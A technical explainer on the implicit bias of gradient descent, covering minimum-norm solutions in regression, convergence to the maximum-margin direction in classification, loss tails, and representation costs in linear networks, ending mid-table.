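# The implicit bias of gradient descent toward minimum-norm and maximum-margin solutions in deep ReLU networks, and how depth changes it

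## Why the training method decides which solution a network learns

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels on a set of training examples. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Most modern networks are overparameterised, which means they have enough parameters that many different settings fit the training data exactly. The loss depends only on the training examples, so it is the same for all of these settings, even though they can give quite different answers on other inputs.

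When several solutions fit the data equally well, the training method still favours some over others, even with no penalty term in the loss. This preference is called implicit bias, or implicit regularisation. In many of the cases that theorists have worked out, training favours parameters of small overall size or, in classification, a wide margin between the decision boundary and the training examples. Those cases are mostly simple, as Rudoler, Tan and colleagues note in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026), such as shallow or linear networks, or gradient descent that uses the whole dataset at every step.

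### Networks that could memorise

The modern form of the question goes back to an experiment in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014). They trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and kept adding hidden units. On MNIST, 32 units were enough to reach zero training error. Test error kept falling as they added more, although textbook statistics predicts that it should rise because the extra units give the network room to overfit. They used no penalty on the weights and ran training to convergence. They still found no significant overfitting when they randomly changed five percent of the labels. They guessed that the optimiser tends to find solutions of low complexity, where complexity is probably measured by some norm of the weights.

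In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones and trained a convolutional network with about 1.65 million parameters on the 50,000 images. It reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 9.78% on the test set, which is chance level. With the true labels, the same network reached 85.75% on the test set without data augmentation and weight penalties, and 89.05% with them. Because the architecture was the same in both cases, what it can represent cannot by itself explain the difference in test accuracy, and the explicit penalties had too small an effect to explain it. Zhang and colleagues called explicit regularisation "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling generalisation error.

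The training method is one possible reason that large networks generalise, but not the only one. Neyshabur and colleagues assumed that the vast majority of zero-error solutions in large networks would overfit badly, which would mean that the optimiser alone explains why training avoids them. Later work tests this assumption without an optimiser, by drawing weights at random and keeping only the networks that fit the data. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) proves a generalisation bound for typical networks sampled this way when a narrow network generated the labels. *Deep lifts* (2026) studies the same kind of sampling and notes that earlier proofs had not covered deep networks with continuous weights, or label noise in a general setting. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) seeks an explanation based on the model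 alone.

*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) compares randomly drawn networks with networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a few examples at a time. Extra width improved the SGD networks but left the random ones mostly unchanged, and the SGD networks had larger margins. Extra depth harmed both kinds about equally, which suggests that the architecture was responsible. So some of what seems to be the optimiser's effect probably comes from the architecture. The narrower question of which fitting solution gradient descent picks has an exact answer in simple models.

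### Scaling a network, and the cost of a function

A ReLU network of depth $L$ sends its input $x$ through $L$ weight matrices and applies the function $\sigma(z)=\max\{0,z\}$ to every coordinate in between:

$$f(\theta;x)=W_L\,\sigma\big(W_{L-1}\cdots\sigma(W_1x)\cdots\big).$$

The vector $\theta$ contains all the network's weights, and $\|\theta\|$ is its Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squared weights. With training loss $\mathcal L$ and step size $\eta$, gradient descent updates the weights by $\theta(t+1)=\theta(t)-\eta\nabla\mathcal L(\theta(t))$. Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, and it follows the differential equation $d\theta/dt=-\nabla\mathcal L(\theta)$. Many theorems concern gradient flow because it is often easier to analyse, as Vardi remarks in the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022). ReLU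 has no derivative at zero, so the theory there uses the Clarke subdifferential, the set of all weighted averages of the limits of gradients at points approaching the one in question.

The network above has no bias terms, the constants that practitioners usually add inside each layer. Leaving them out gives it a property on which most of the theory leans. Take depth 2 with a single output, $f(\theta;x)=\sum_j v_j\,\sigma(u_j\cdot x)$, and multiply every weight by some $c>0$. Inside each unit, $\sigma(c\,u_j\cdot x)=c\,\sigma(u_j\cdot x)$, because a positive factor passes straight through a ReLU. The outer weight contributes a second factor, so

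$$\sum_j (c\,v_j)\,\sigma(c\,u_j\cdot x)=c^2 f(\theta;x).$$

A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its parameters by $c > 0$ multiplies its output by $c^L$. The main example is a bias-free ReLU network of depth $L$, in which each layer contributes one factor of $c$. Adding a bias at the output of a two-layer network breaks homogeneity, because the bias scales by $c$ while the rest of the output scales by $c^2$. Skip connections, which carry a signal past one or more layers, break it for the same reason.

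Scaling can also happen inside one unit. Multiply $u$ by $\gamma>0$ and divide $v$ by $\gamma$, and the function $v\,\sigma(u\cdot x)$ stays exactly as it was while the parameter norm changes. The size of the weights is therefore a poor description of the function. Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, start from this observation and charge each function its cheapest price. With the squared norm as the price, the representation cost is

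$$R(f)=\inf\{\|\theta\|^2 : f(\theta;\cdot)=f\},$$

the smallest squared parameter norm with which a given architecture can represent $f$. For a single ReLU unit the calculation takes one line, since $v^2+\|u\|^2\ge 2|v|\|u\|$, with equality when the two layers have equal norm. A unit with $v=1$ and $\|u\|=4$ has squared norm 17. Rebalanced to $v=2$ and $\|u\|=2$, it computes the same function at a cost of 8. The architecture is part of the definition, and a change of depth can make a different function the cheap one.

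### One equation, many solutions

Linear regression shows clearly how the training method selects a solution. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the $n$ inputs $x_i$, and let $y$ be the vector of targets. If there are more weights than examples and the rows are linearly independent, then $Xw=y$ has infinitely many solutions. The gradient of the loss $\tfrac12\|Xw-y\|^2$ is $X^\top(Xw-y)$, which is a weighted sum of the inputs, so each step of gradient descent adds a linear combination of the inputs to $w$. If training starts from $w=0$, then $w$ always stays in the span of the inputs.

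Suppose training converges to an exact fit $\hat w$ (with small enough steps it does: under gradient flow the error $r=Xw-y$ obeys $dr/dt=-XX^\top r$ and dies away exponentially). Any other exact fit has the form $\hat w+z$ with $Xz=0$, which means that $z$ is perpendicular to every data point. Since $\hat w$ lies in the span of the data, $z$ is perpendicular to $\hat w$ too, and by Pythagoras

$$\|\hat w+z\|^2=\|\hat w\|^2+\|z\|^2.$$

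Gradient descent started from zero finds the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, even though the loss contains no norm term. Zhang and colleagues gave the span argument for SGD, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the proof for gradient flow. From a different starting point, gradient descent reaches the solution nearest to that point.

Take a single example with input $(1,\tfrac23)$ and target 1, so that the only requirement is

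$$w_1+\tfrac23 w_2=1.$$

The solutions form a line. Every gradient step from the origin is a multiple of $(1,\tfrac23)$, so $w_2$ equals two thirds of $w_1$ throughout training, and the path meets the line at $(\tfrac{9}{13},\tfrac{6}{13})$, which has a Euclidean norm of about 0.83. The point $(1,0)$ is also a solution. It is sparse because it gives the second input zero weight, and it has a smaller sum of absolute values, 1 against $\tfrac{15}{13}$. But its Euclidean norm is larger, at 1, and gradient descent on $w$ from zero cannot reach it.

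The same weighted sum can be written as a small two-layer network, with $w_1=u_1v_1$ and $w_2=u_2v_2$, without changing the set of possible predictors. By the inequality used for the ReLU unit, the representation cost becomes $2(|w_1|+|w_2|)$. The sparse solution $(1,0)$ now has the lowest cost of any fit, at 2, compared with about 2.31 for the other solution. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to reach the minimum-norm solution. However, Zhao studies a closely related model, in which each $w_i$ is the square of a trainable number, and shows that under regularity conditions gradient flow comes close to the non-negative solution with the smallest sum if it starts near enough to zero.

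Weight decay, the standard explicit penalty, favours small norm by adding $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ to the loss. In the example, the minimiser becomes $(1,\tfrac23)/(\tfrac{13}{9}+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=1$ the prediction is $\tfrac{13}{22}\approx0.59$ instead of the target 1, so the penalty worsens the fit. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, the minimiser approaches $(\tfrac{9}{13},\tfrac{6}{13})$, so in linear regression the implicit bias of gradient descent from zero matches an explicit penalty of vanishing strength. Rudoler and colleagues look for such equivalent penalties experimentally. They treat the trained weights as the minimiser of the loss plus an unknown penalty, and fit the penalty whose gradient cancels that of the loss. At an exact fit the loss gradient is zero, which leaves nothing for the penalty's gradient to cancel, so they need the other form of their method, which uses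 the steps taken during training.

The norm of a solution does not predict test error on its own. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST exactly with the minimum-norm solution of a kernel method, which is linear regression on transformed inputs, and got a test error of 1.2%. When they preprocessed the images with wavelets, the error fell to 0.6%, even though the norm rose from about 220 to 390. Because preprocessing changed how the images were represented, this comparison does not show that a solution with a larger norm to the same equations would have done better.

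Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) raise a more general objection in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. They point out that classical theorems connect generalisation to the limited capacity of a whole class of models, and say they know of no theorem that connects it to the low norm of a single model. Vardi is more optimistic about linear regression, where standard norm-based bounds are available. These bounds also concern a class, made up of all predictors whose norm is at most a certain value, and they help only if that value is small enough for the amount of data. Vardi concedes that nobody knows how tight the corresponding bounds are for nonlinear networks.

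### Classification, where the loss has no minimum

With labels $y_n=\pm1$, the usual loss is the logistic loss, $\sum_n\log(1+e^{-q_n})$, where $q_n=y_nf(\theta;x_n)$ is positive when the network classifies example $n$ correctly. This loss is called exponential-tailed because each term shrinks like $e^{-q_n}$ as $q_n$ grows, without ever reaching zero. For the earlier example $(1,\tfrac23)$, with label $+1$ and a linear classifier, $w=(\tfrac{9}{13},\tfrac{6}{13})$ gives $q=1$ and a loss of 0.313. Doubling $w$ lowers the loss to 0.127, and multiplying the original $w$ by ten lowers it to 0.000045. Scaling $w$ up further always lowers the loss, so no finite $w$ minimizes it.

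Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, turn this into a short proof. Suppose some vector $w_*$ classifies every example correctly. Its inner product with the gradient at any $w$ is

$$w_*\cdot\nabla\mathcal L(w)=\sum_n \ell'(y_n\,w\cdot x_n)\;y_n\,w_*\cdot x_n ,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example. The slope $\ell'$ is negative everywhere and $y_n\,w_*\cdot x_n$ is positive, so every term is negative and the gradient vanishes at no finite $w$. Gradient descent with a suitably small step drives the gradient to zero all the same, and it can do that only if $\|w\|$ grows without bound. (Neyshabur and colleagues had met this problem in 2014, and flattened their loss at large margins so that a minimum would exist.)

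The parameters therefore have no endpoint that "minimum norm" could describe, but their direction $\theta/\|\theta\|$ can still converge, which is called directional convergence. The direction alone determines the predicted class, because rescaling the parameters of a homogeneous network by a positive factor never changes the sign of its output.

To compare directions one needs a measure that ignores length. The margin of a network on a dataset is $q_{\min}(\theta)=\min_n q_n(\theta)$, the smallest score by which it gets any training example right. Scaling $\theta$ by $c$ multiplies the margin by $c^L$, so Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, divide that factor out and work with the normalised margin $\bar\gamma(\theta)=q_{\min}(\theta)/\|\theta\|^L$. The natural target for training is then the max-margin problem:

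$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_nf(\theta;x_n)\ge1\ \text{ for every } n.$$

Minimising the norm is equivalent to maximising the normalised margin here. If $\theta$ classifies every example correctly, scaling it by $\alpha$ satisfies the constraints once $\alpha^Lq_{\min}(\theta)\ge1$. The shortest admissible vector in that direction therefore has $\alpha=q_{\min}(\theta)^{-1/L}$, and the objective there equals $\tfrac12\bar\gamma(\theta)^{-2/L}$, which is smallest in the direction with the largest normalised margin. For linear classifiers, Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent converges to this direction, which in the one-example case is again that of $(\tfrac{9}{13},\tfrac{6}{13})$.

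In deeper networks the constraints are not convex, and the theorems about training usually promise something weaker than a solution of the problem. They promise a KKT point, one that satisfies the first-order (Karush-Kuhn-Tucker) conditions. These require that $\theta$ meet the constraints and that there be multipliers $\lambda_n\ge0$ with

$$\theta=\sum_n\lambda_n\,y_n\nabla_\theta f(\theta;x_n),\qquad \lambda_n\big(y_nf(\theta;x_n)-1\big)=0 .$$

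At a KKT point, the parameter vector is a non-negative combination of the gradients of the scores $q_n$ for examples with margin exactly 1. At the kinks of a ReLU network, elements of the Clarke subdifferential replace the gradients. Every optimum of the max-margin problem is a KKT point. The converse holds for convex problems, such as the linear one, but *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) shows that for networks, a KKT point might not even be a local optimum.

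In the two-layer version of the running example, a point can satisfy the KKT conditions without being even a local minimum. The constraint is $u_1v_1+\tfrac23u_2v_2\ge1$, and the optimum is $u_1=v_1=1$ with the other two weights at zero, for a squared norm of 2. The KKT conditions also hold, with $\lambda=\tfrac32$, at $u_2=v_2=\sqrt{3/2}$ and $u_1=v_1=0$, where the squared norm is 3. They hold there because the constraint's gradient with respect to $u_1$ is proportional to $v_1$, which is zero, and the same is true with the roles exchanged. Raising $u_1$ and $v_1$ to a tiny $\varepsilon$ adds $2\varepsilon^2$ to the squared norm, but the resulting gain in margin allows $u_2$ and $v_2$ to shrink, which reduces the squared norm by $3\varepsilon^2$.

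## 2017 to 2018: linear classifiers and the maximum-margin direction

For linear classifiers, every KKT point solves the max-margin problem. Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent on these classifiers converges to the max-margin direction, and they derived the rate of convergence. This convergence is extremely slow, which affects how practitioners should interpret their training curves.

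### The theorem and why it holds

We multiply each input by its label and write $x_n$ for the product $y_nx_n$, so a classifier $w$ classifies example $n$ correctly when $w\cdot x_n>0$. Soudry and colleagues assume that the data are linearly separable, meaning that some $w$ classifies every example correctly. They also assume that the loss $\ell(u)$, where $u=w\cdot x_n$, is positive and decreases steadily to zero. Its slope must change at a rate of at most $\beta$ and must not approach zero for badly misclassified examples. Finally, for large $u$, $-\ell'(u)$ must lie between $(1-e^{-\mu_-u})e^{-u}$ and $(1+e^{-\mu_+u})e^{-u}$ for some positive constants $\mu_-$ and $\mu_+$, up to a rescaling of the data and the step size. The logistic loss meets all these conditions. The exponential loss $e^{-u}$ has unbounded curvature, but the result still covers it if the step size is below $1/\mathcal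 L(w(0))$.

Under these assumptions, gradient descent from any starting point, with any sufficiently small fixed step size, behaves as

$$w(t)=\hat w\log t+\rho(t).$$

The vector $\hat w$ solves the max-margin problem, which the hard-margin support vector machine (SVM) solves explicitly. The residual $\rho(t)$ grows at most like $\log\log t$, and it is bounded for almost all datasets, which covers data drawn from any continuous distribution with probability one. In both cases $\hat w\log t$ grows faster than $\rho(t)$, so $w(t)/\|w(t)\|$ converges to $\hat w/\|\hat w\|$. The starting point affects only the residual here, whereas in linear regression it determines which solution gradient descent finds.

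The idea of the proof is easiest to see with the exponential loss. The norm of $w$ grows without bound, so suppose that $w(t)$ is close to $g(t)\,w_\infty$ for some fixed direction $w_\infty$ and a growing factor $g(t)$. The negative gradient is

$$-\nabla\mathcal L(w)=\sum_n e^{-w\cdot x_n}\,x_n ,$$

and example $n$ enters it with a weight of roughly $e^{-g(t)\,w_\infty\cdot x_n}$. Compare an example with $w_\infty\cdot x_n=1$ to one with $w_\infty\cdot x_n=1.5$. When $g=20$, the weight of the latter is smaller by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Eventually only the examples with the smallest margin matter, and these are the support vectors. Since $w(t)$ is the starting point plus a sum of gradient steps, and the starting point becomes negligible, the limit must be a non-negative combination of support vectors. Rescaled so that its smallest margin is 1, it satisfies

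$$\hat w=\sum_n\alpha_nx_n,\qquad \alpha_n\ge0,\qquad \alpha_n=0\ \text{ unless }\ \hat w\cdot x_n=1 .$$

These are the KKT conditions of the SVM problem, which is convex, so $\hat w$ solves it. The logarithm arises because margins of size $\log t$ give a gradient of size $1/t$, and steps of size $1/t$ add up to $\log t$.

This sketch assumes that the direction converges. For gradient flow with the exponential loss, Soudry and colleagues prove it in a few lines. Choose a vector $\tilde w$ with $e^{-\tilde w\cdot x_n}=\alpha_n$ for every support vector, and let $r(t)=w(t)-\hat w\log t-\tilde w$ be what remains. Writing $S$ for the set of support vectors, one finds

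$$\tfrac12\frac{d}{dt}\|r\|^2=\frac1t\sum_{n\in S}\alpha_n\big(e^{-r\cdot x_n}-1\big)\,r\cdot x_n+\sum_{n\notin S}e^{-w\cdot x_n}\,r\cdot x_n .$$

The sum over support vectors is never positive, because $z(e^{-z}-1)\le0$ for every real $z$. The sum over the remaining examples is at most a constant times $t^{-\theta}$, where $\theta$ is the smallest margin $\hat w$ gives any of them. Since $\theta>1$, the integral of $t^{-\theta}$ is finite, so $r$ stays bounded.

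### Two points, solved exactly

Take the two points $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$, with labels already absorbed, and run gradient flow from zero on the exponential loss $e^{-w_1}+e^{-2w_2}$. The two weights evolve separately, by $dw_1/dt=e^{-w_1}$ and $dw_2/dt=2e^{-2w_2}$, with solutions

$$w_1=\log(1+t),\qquad w_2=\tfrac12\log(1+4t).$$

The max-margin vector is $\hat w=(1,\tfrac12)$, because the constraints are $w_1\ge1$ and $2w_2\ge1$. Its ratio $w_2/w_1$ is 0.5 and its normalised margin is about 0.894. Training starts in the direction $(1,2)$, the sum of the inputs, and then turns toward $\hat w$.

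| Time $t$ | Training loss | $w_2/w_1$ | Shortfall in normalised margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.115 | 0.77 | 0.104 |
| 1,000 | 0.00125 | 0.60 | 0.037 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000125 | 0.55 | 0.018 |

Between the last two rows, the loss falls by a factor of a thousand, but the shortfall in the margin only halves. For large $t$ the ratio is close to $0.5+\log 2/\log t$, so it reaches 0.51 only at about $t=2^{100}$, or $10^{30}$. The residual tends to $(0,\log2)$. The formula for $\tilde w$ gives the same answer, since $\hat w=1\cdot(1,0)+\tfrac14\cdot(0,2)$ and $e^{-2\tilde w_2}=\tfrac14$.

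Soudry and colleagues prove that these rates hold generally. The loss falls like $1/t$, while the gap to the maximum margin closes like $1/\log t$. For almost all datasets, the distance between $w/\|w\|$ and its limit also shrinks like $1/\log t$. The single data point $(1,0)$ shows that the rate for the direction cannot be improved. Gradient flow never changes $w_2$ in this example, so the effect of a non-zero starting value of $w_2$ on the direction fades only because $w_1$ grows like $\log t$.

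The distance in direction can shrink as slowly as $\log\log t/\log t$ in degenerate datasets, where some support vector lies exactly on the margin but has $\alpha_n=0$ and so doesn't contribute to $\hat w$. For example, the points $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ both have margin 1 under $\hat w=(1,0)$, but $\hat w$ is a multiple of the first point alone. The second point still increases $w_2$ at a rate of about $e^{-w_2}/t$, so $w_2$ grows like $\log\log t$. Shifting the second point slightly to the left or right makes the dataset nondegenerate.

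The slow rate describes late training, and rough alignment comes much sooner. In the two-point example, the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $\hat w$ is already 0.98 at $t=10$. *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (Bao, 2026) analyses this early phase for the exponential loss. Its bound guarantees a given rough alignment far sooner than the asymptotic rate suggests. However, if the inputs have length at most 1 and the maximum margin is $\gamma$, the guarantee typically extends only to a cosine of about $\sqrt\gamma$, compared with $\gamma$ from the classical analysis of the perceptron, an early training rule for linear classifiers. For a margin of 0.04, the guaranteed cosine would be about 0.2.

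### Rising validation loss with falling error

The growth of the norm can also increase the validation loss. If $\hat w$ misclassifies a validation example, so that $\hat w\cdot x<0$, the example's score becomes more negative as $w(t)$ grows along $\hat w$, and its logistic loss grows in proportion to $\log t$. Soudry and colleagues conclude that one such example makes the total validation loss grow at least logarithmically, even while the classifier improves.

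Adding two validation points, $(1,-1.5)$ and $(1,-3)$, to the example above shows both effects at the same time. Labels are again absorbed. At $t=10$ the classifier gets both points wrong, and their logistic losses sum to 4.12. By $t=1{,}000$ the direction has turned far enough to classify $(1,-1.5)$ correctly, but the summed loss has risen to 5.94 because the score of $(1,-3)$ has dropped from $-3.2$ to $-5.5$.

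Most image classifiers have more than two classes and train with the cross-entropy loss, which generalises the logistic loss. Soudry and colleagues extended the theorem to multiclass linear predictors trained with this loss, for almost all datasets. The weights converge in direction to the set of weight vectors with the smallest total squared norm for which the correct class's score exceeds every other score by at least 1. They also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 using SGD with momentum, a constant step size and no explicit regularisation, and recorded the following values.

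| Epoch | Weight norm | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.54 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Over the whole run, the validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell by 3.5 percentage points. Stopping training when the validation loss began to rise would have produced a worse classifier, so Soudry and colleagues recommend watching the validation error instead.

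The run is weaker evidence that a growing margin improves accuracy. Most of the gain came by epoch 400, when the network still misclassified a few training images. The training error was zero at both epoch 2,000 and epoch 4,000, and the validation error differed by only 0.02 points between them. The theorem for linear predictors also does not apply to a convolutional network whose layers all train together, so the comparison with the linear case is an analogy.

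### Why the tail of the loss matters

The proof relies on the exponential weights to silence all examples except the support vectors. A loss that decays more slowly leads somewhere else. Take the same two training points, with a loss that behaves like $1/u$ for large $u$. Its slope is $-1/u^2$, so at late times

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt}\approx\frac1{w_1^2},\qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt}\approx\frac{2}{(2w_2)^2}=\frac1{2w_2^2},$$

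and $w_2/w_1$ tends to $2^{-1/3}\approx0.79$ instead of 0.5. At that ratio the point $(0,2)$ has a score 1.59 times that of $(1,0)$, and its weight in the gradient stays at about 40% of the other's, however long training runs. With an exponential tail this weight would have gone to zero, and $w$ would have kept turning until the two scores matched to leading order. A loss that decays like $1/u^2$ gives a limiting ratio of 0.71, which is closer to the max-margin value.

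Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019) show in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent converges to the max-margin direction if the slope of the loss eventually shrinks faster than every power of $1/u$. The result assumes that the loss goes to zero, that the weights and gradients both converge in direction, and that some technical conditions hold to exclude oscillating tails. Losses with polynomial tails do not in general lead to the max-margin direction. Neither does the hinge loss, $\max(0,1-u)$, which is the usual loss for support vector machines with an explicit penalty. It is exactly zero once every margin reaches 1, so gradient descent typically stops at a finite point that depends on where it started.

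Nacson and colleagues found that, among the tails that lead to the maximum margin, lighter ones do not reach it sooner, even though they suppress the other examples faster. For a slope of $-e^{-u^2}$, their bound on the margin gap is of order $1/\sqrt{\log t}$, which is worse than the exponential tail's $1/\log t$, and some datasets attain it. The weights grow only like $\sqrt{\log t}$ in that case, so the residual takes longer to fade. Tails heavier than exponential cannot beat $1/\log t$ either. Within the family of losses they study, the exponential tail therefore has the best possible rate for a fixed step size. They call this result somewhat surprising and had no intuitive explanation for it.

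Larger steps speed up convergence to the maximum margin far more than a different loss does. Nacson and colleagues divided each gradient by the current loss, to compensate for the gradient's shrinking size, and used steps of $1/\sqrt{t+1}$. This reduced the margin gap for the exponential loss to order $\log t/\sqrt t$. Later methods reach $1/t$ and, with acceleration, $\log t/t^2$, according to *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026).

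Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020) prove a broader result, with no assumption on the tail of the loss, in *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses*. The regularisation path consists of the minimisers $\bar w(B)$ of the loss among all vectors of norm at most $B$. For every convex loss that decreases strictly to zero, gradient descent with small steps and the regularisation path have the same limiting direction on separable data whenever either has one. The proof uses the fact that a small gradient step on a convex function never increases the distance to a point with lower loss. The distance from $w(t)$ to $\bar w(B)$ therefore cannot grow while $\|w(t)\|$ is below $B$, so the two paths cannot have different limiting directions.

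The correspondence between implicit bias and a vanishing explicit penalty, familiar from linear regression, thus holds for classification too. It does not guarantee a good margin, and for some losses the direction does not converge. For a loss that decays like $u^{-b}$, Ji and colleagues prove that the limiting margin is at least of order $n^{-1/(b+1)}$ for $n$ examples, and they construct a dataset on which it is no better. With $b=1$ this bound is of order $1/\sqrt n$, so the guarantee weakens as the dataset grows.

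### The parallel with boosting

Much of this had a precedent in work on AdaBoost, an algorithm from the 1990s that builds a strong classifier as a weighted sum of many simple ones. AdaBoost is equivalent to minimizing the exponential loss by coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the steepest slope at each step. Researchers had noticed that AdaBoost produces large margins, and by 2013 they had proved that it converges to the largest $L_1$ margin if the steps are small enough. The $L_1$ margin is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute values of the weights instead of by their Euclidean norm.

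The two methods behave differently on the single example $(1,\tfrac23)$. The loss is always steeper in $w_1$ than in $w_2$, so coordinate descent from zero changes only $w_1$. It converges to the sparse direction $(1,0)$, which has the largest $L_1$ margin, while gradient descent moves along $(1,\tfrac23)$ as before. Both methods drive the loss to zero, and their directions differ only because they use different measures of step length.

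Soudry and colleagues credit Rosset and colleagues with a 2004 proof that a vanishing $L_1$ or $L_2$ penalty on losses of this type also leads to the corresponding maximum margin. That proof concerns the minimisers of a penalised loss, so it does not show what an algorithm without a penalty would do. The result for gradient descent does not extend to every optimiser. In an experiment by Soudry and colleagues, the adaptive method Adam had not reached the Euclidean max-margin direction after two million epochs.

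### Intercepts and data that no line separates

The theorem concerns classifiers of the form $w\cdot x$, whose boundary passes through the origin. Practitioners usually add an intercept $b$, for instance by appending a constant 1 to every input. The theorem then holds in the enlarged space, where gradient descent minimises $\|w\|^2+b^2$ subject to the margin constraints. The standard SVM minimises $\|w\|^2$ alone, so the two methods can produce different boundaries.

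For a positive example at $(2,1)$ and a negative one at $(0,1)$, the SVM puts the boundary on the vertical line $x_1=1$, at distance 1 from both points, using $w=(1,0)$ and $b=-1$. With the extra term $b^2$, the objective $\|w\|^2+b^2$ is 2 for that solution but 1.5 for the tilted solution $w=(1,-\tfrac12)$, $b=-\tfrac12$. Gradient descent converges to the direction of the tilted solution, whose boundary is about 0.89 from each point. "Maximum margin" therefore refers to a margin in the space of all trained parameters, which need not be the widest gap in the input space.

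Real data are often not separable. *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2018) shows that every dataset splits in a unique way into a separable part and a remainder. An example belongs to the separable part if some vector classifies it correctly without misclassifying any other example, where a score of zero does not count as a misclassification. In the remainder, any vector that classifies one example correctly misclassifies another, so the combined loss on these examples has a finite minimum.

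Gradient descent then approaches a ray $\bar v+r\,\bar u$ with $r$ growing without bound. The fixed offset $\bar v$ minimises the loss on the remainder, and $\bar u$ is the max-margin direction for the separable part among vectors perpendicular to the remainder. For example, suppose the data points, each multiplied by its label, are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-2)$. No $w$ gives positive scores to both of the last two, so they form the remainder. Under the exponential loss, $w_2$ converges to the minimiser of $e^{-w_2}+e^{2w_2}$, which is $-\tfrac13\log2\approx-0.23$, while gradient flow from zero gives $w_1=\log(1+t)$, so the weights approach a horizontal ray that does not pass through the origin.

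The two parts converge at very different speeds. With step size $1/\sqrt{t+1}$ and initialization at zero, the squared distance to the offset shrinks at least as fast as $(\log t)^2/\sqrt t$, but the bound on the squared distance in direction shrinks only as $\log\log t/\log t$. Ji and Telgarsky took much of their method from the analysis of AdaBoost, where earlier authors had found a similar split of the data.

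### Training one layer of a deep network

Soudry and colleagues also drew a first conclusion about deep ReLU networks. Freeze every weight matrix except the one in layer $l$, and suppose that after some time no ReLU input changes sign on any training example. Each ReLU then acts as multiplication by a fixed 0 or 1, so the output on example $n$ is linear in the trained weights:

$$f(x_n)=\tilde x_n\cdot w_l ,$$

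where $w_l$ lists the entries of $W_l$, and $\tilde x_n$ depends on the input, the frozen layers and the pattern of active units. If the loss also goes to zero, the vectors $\tilde x_n$ must be separable, and the linear theorem applies to them. The direction of $w_l$ converges to that of the smallest $w_l$ that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

The case of one trained layer goes beyond the linear one because the loss is not convex in $w_l$ unless that layer is the last. But Soudry and colleagues make two strong assumptions, that the activation pattern freezes and that the loss reaches zero, and derive neither from the training dynamics. When two layers train together, $\tilde x_n$ changes along with the weights, so there is no longer a fixed set of inputs to which the linear theorem could apply.

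## 2018 to 2020: what depth does in linear networks

To study networks whose layers all train together, theorists first removed the ReLUs. This leaves a linear network, $f(x)=W_L\cdots W_1x$, which with a single output computes $w\cdot x$ for the vector $w=(W_L\cdots W_1)^\top$. Extra layers add no new functions, but they change the parameter norm needed to represent each one. Dai, Karzand and Srebro (2021), in *Representation Costs of Linear Neural Networks*, give this as a reason to study such networks, since any effect of the architecture on that norm must come from the way the weights combine.

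### One set of predictors, three costs

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) derives the representation cost of a predictor $w$ in three architectures of depth $L$. The easiest to analyse is the diagonal network, whose hidden layers never mix the input coordinates, so each entry of $w$ is a product of $L$ separate weights, $w_i=a_{1,i}\,a_{2,i}\cdots a_{L,i}$. With $L=2$ this is the network $w_i=u_iv_i$ from the first section.

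The cost follows from the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, by which the average of $L$ non-negative numbers is at least the $L$-th root of their product. Applied to the squared weights behind one coordinate, it gives

$$\sum_{l=1}^L a_{l,i}^2\;\ge\;L\Big(\prod_{l=1}^L a_{l,i}^2\Big)^{1/L}=L\,|w_i|^{2/L},$$

with equality when all $L$ weights have the same absolute value. The coordinates share no weights, so the network can reach equality in all of them at once, and

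$$R(w)=L\sum_i|w_i|^{2/L}.$$

Minimising this is the same as minimising $\|w\|_{2/L}=\big(\sum_i|w_i|^{2/L}\big)^{L/2}$. At $L=1$ this is the Euclidean norm, and at $L=2$ it is the sum of absolute values. For $L>2$ it is only a quasi-norm, because it violates the triangle inequality. At $L=4$, for example, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ both have size 1, but their sum has size 4.

Take again the single example $(1,\tfrac23)$ with a required margin of 1. The table gives $\sum_i|w_i|^{2/L}$ for three predictors that meet the requirement exactly.

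| Depth $L$ | $(\tfrac{9}{13},\tfrac{6}{13})$ | $(1,0)$ | $(0,\tfrac32)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 1 | 2.25 |
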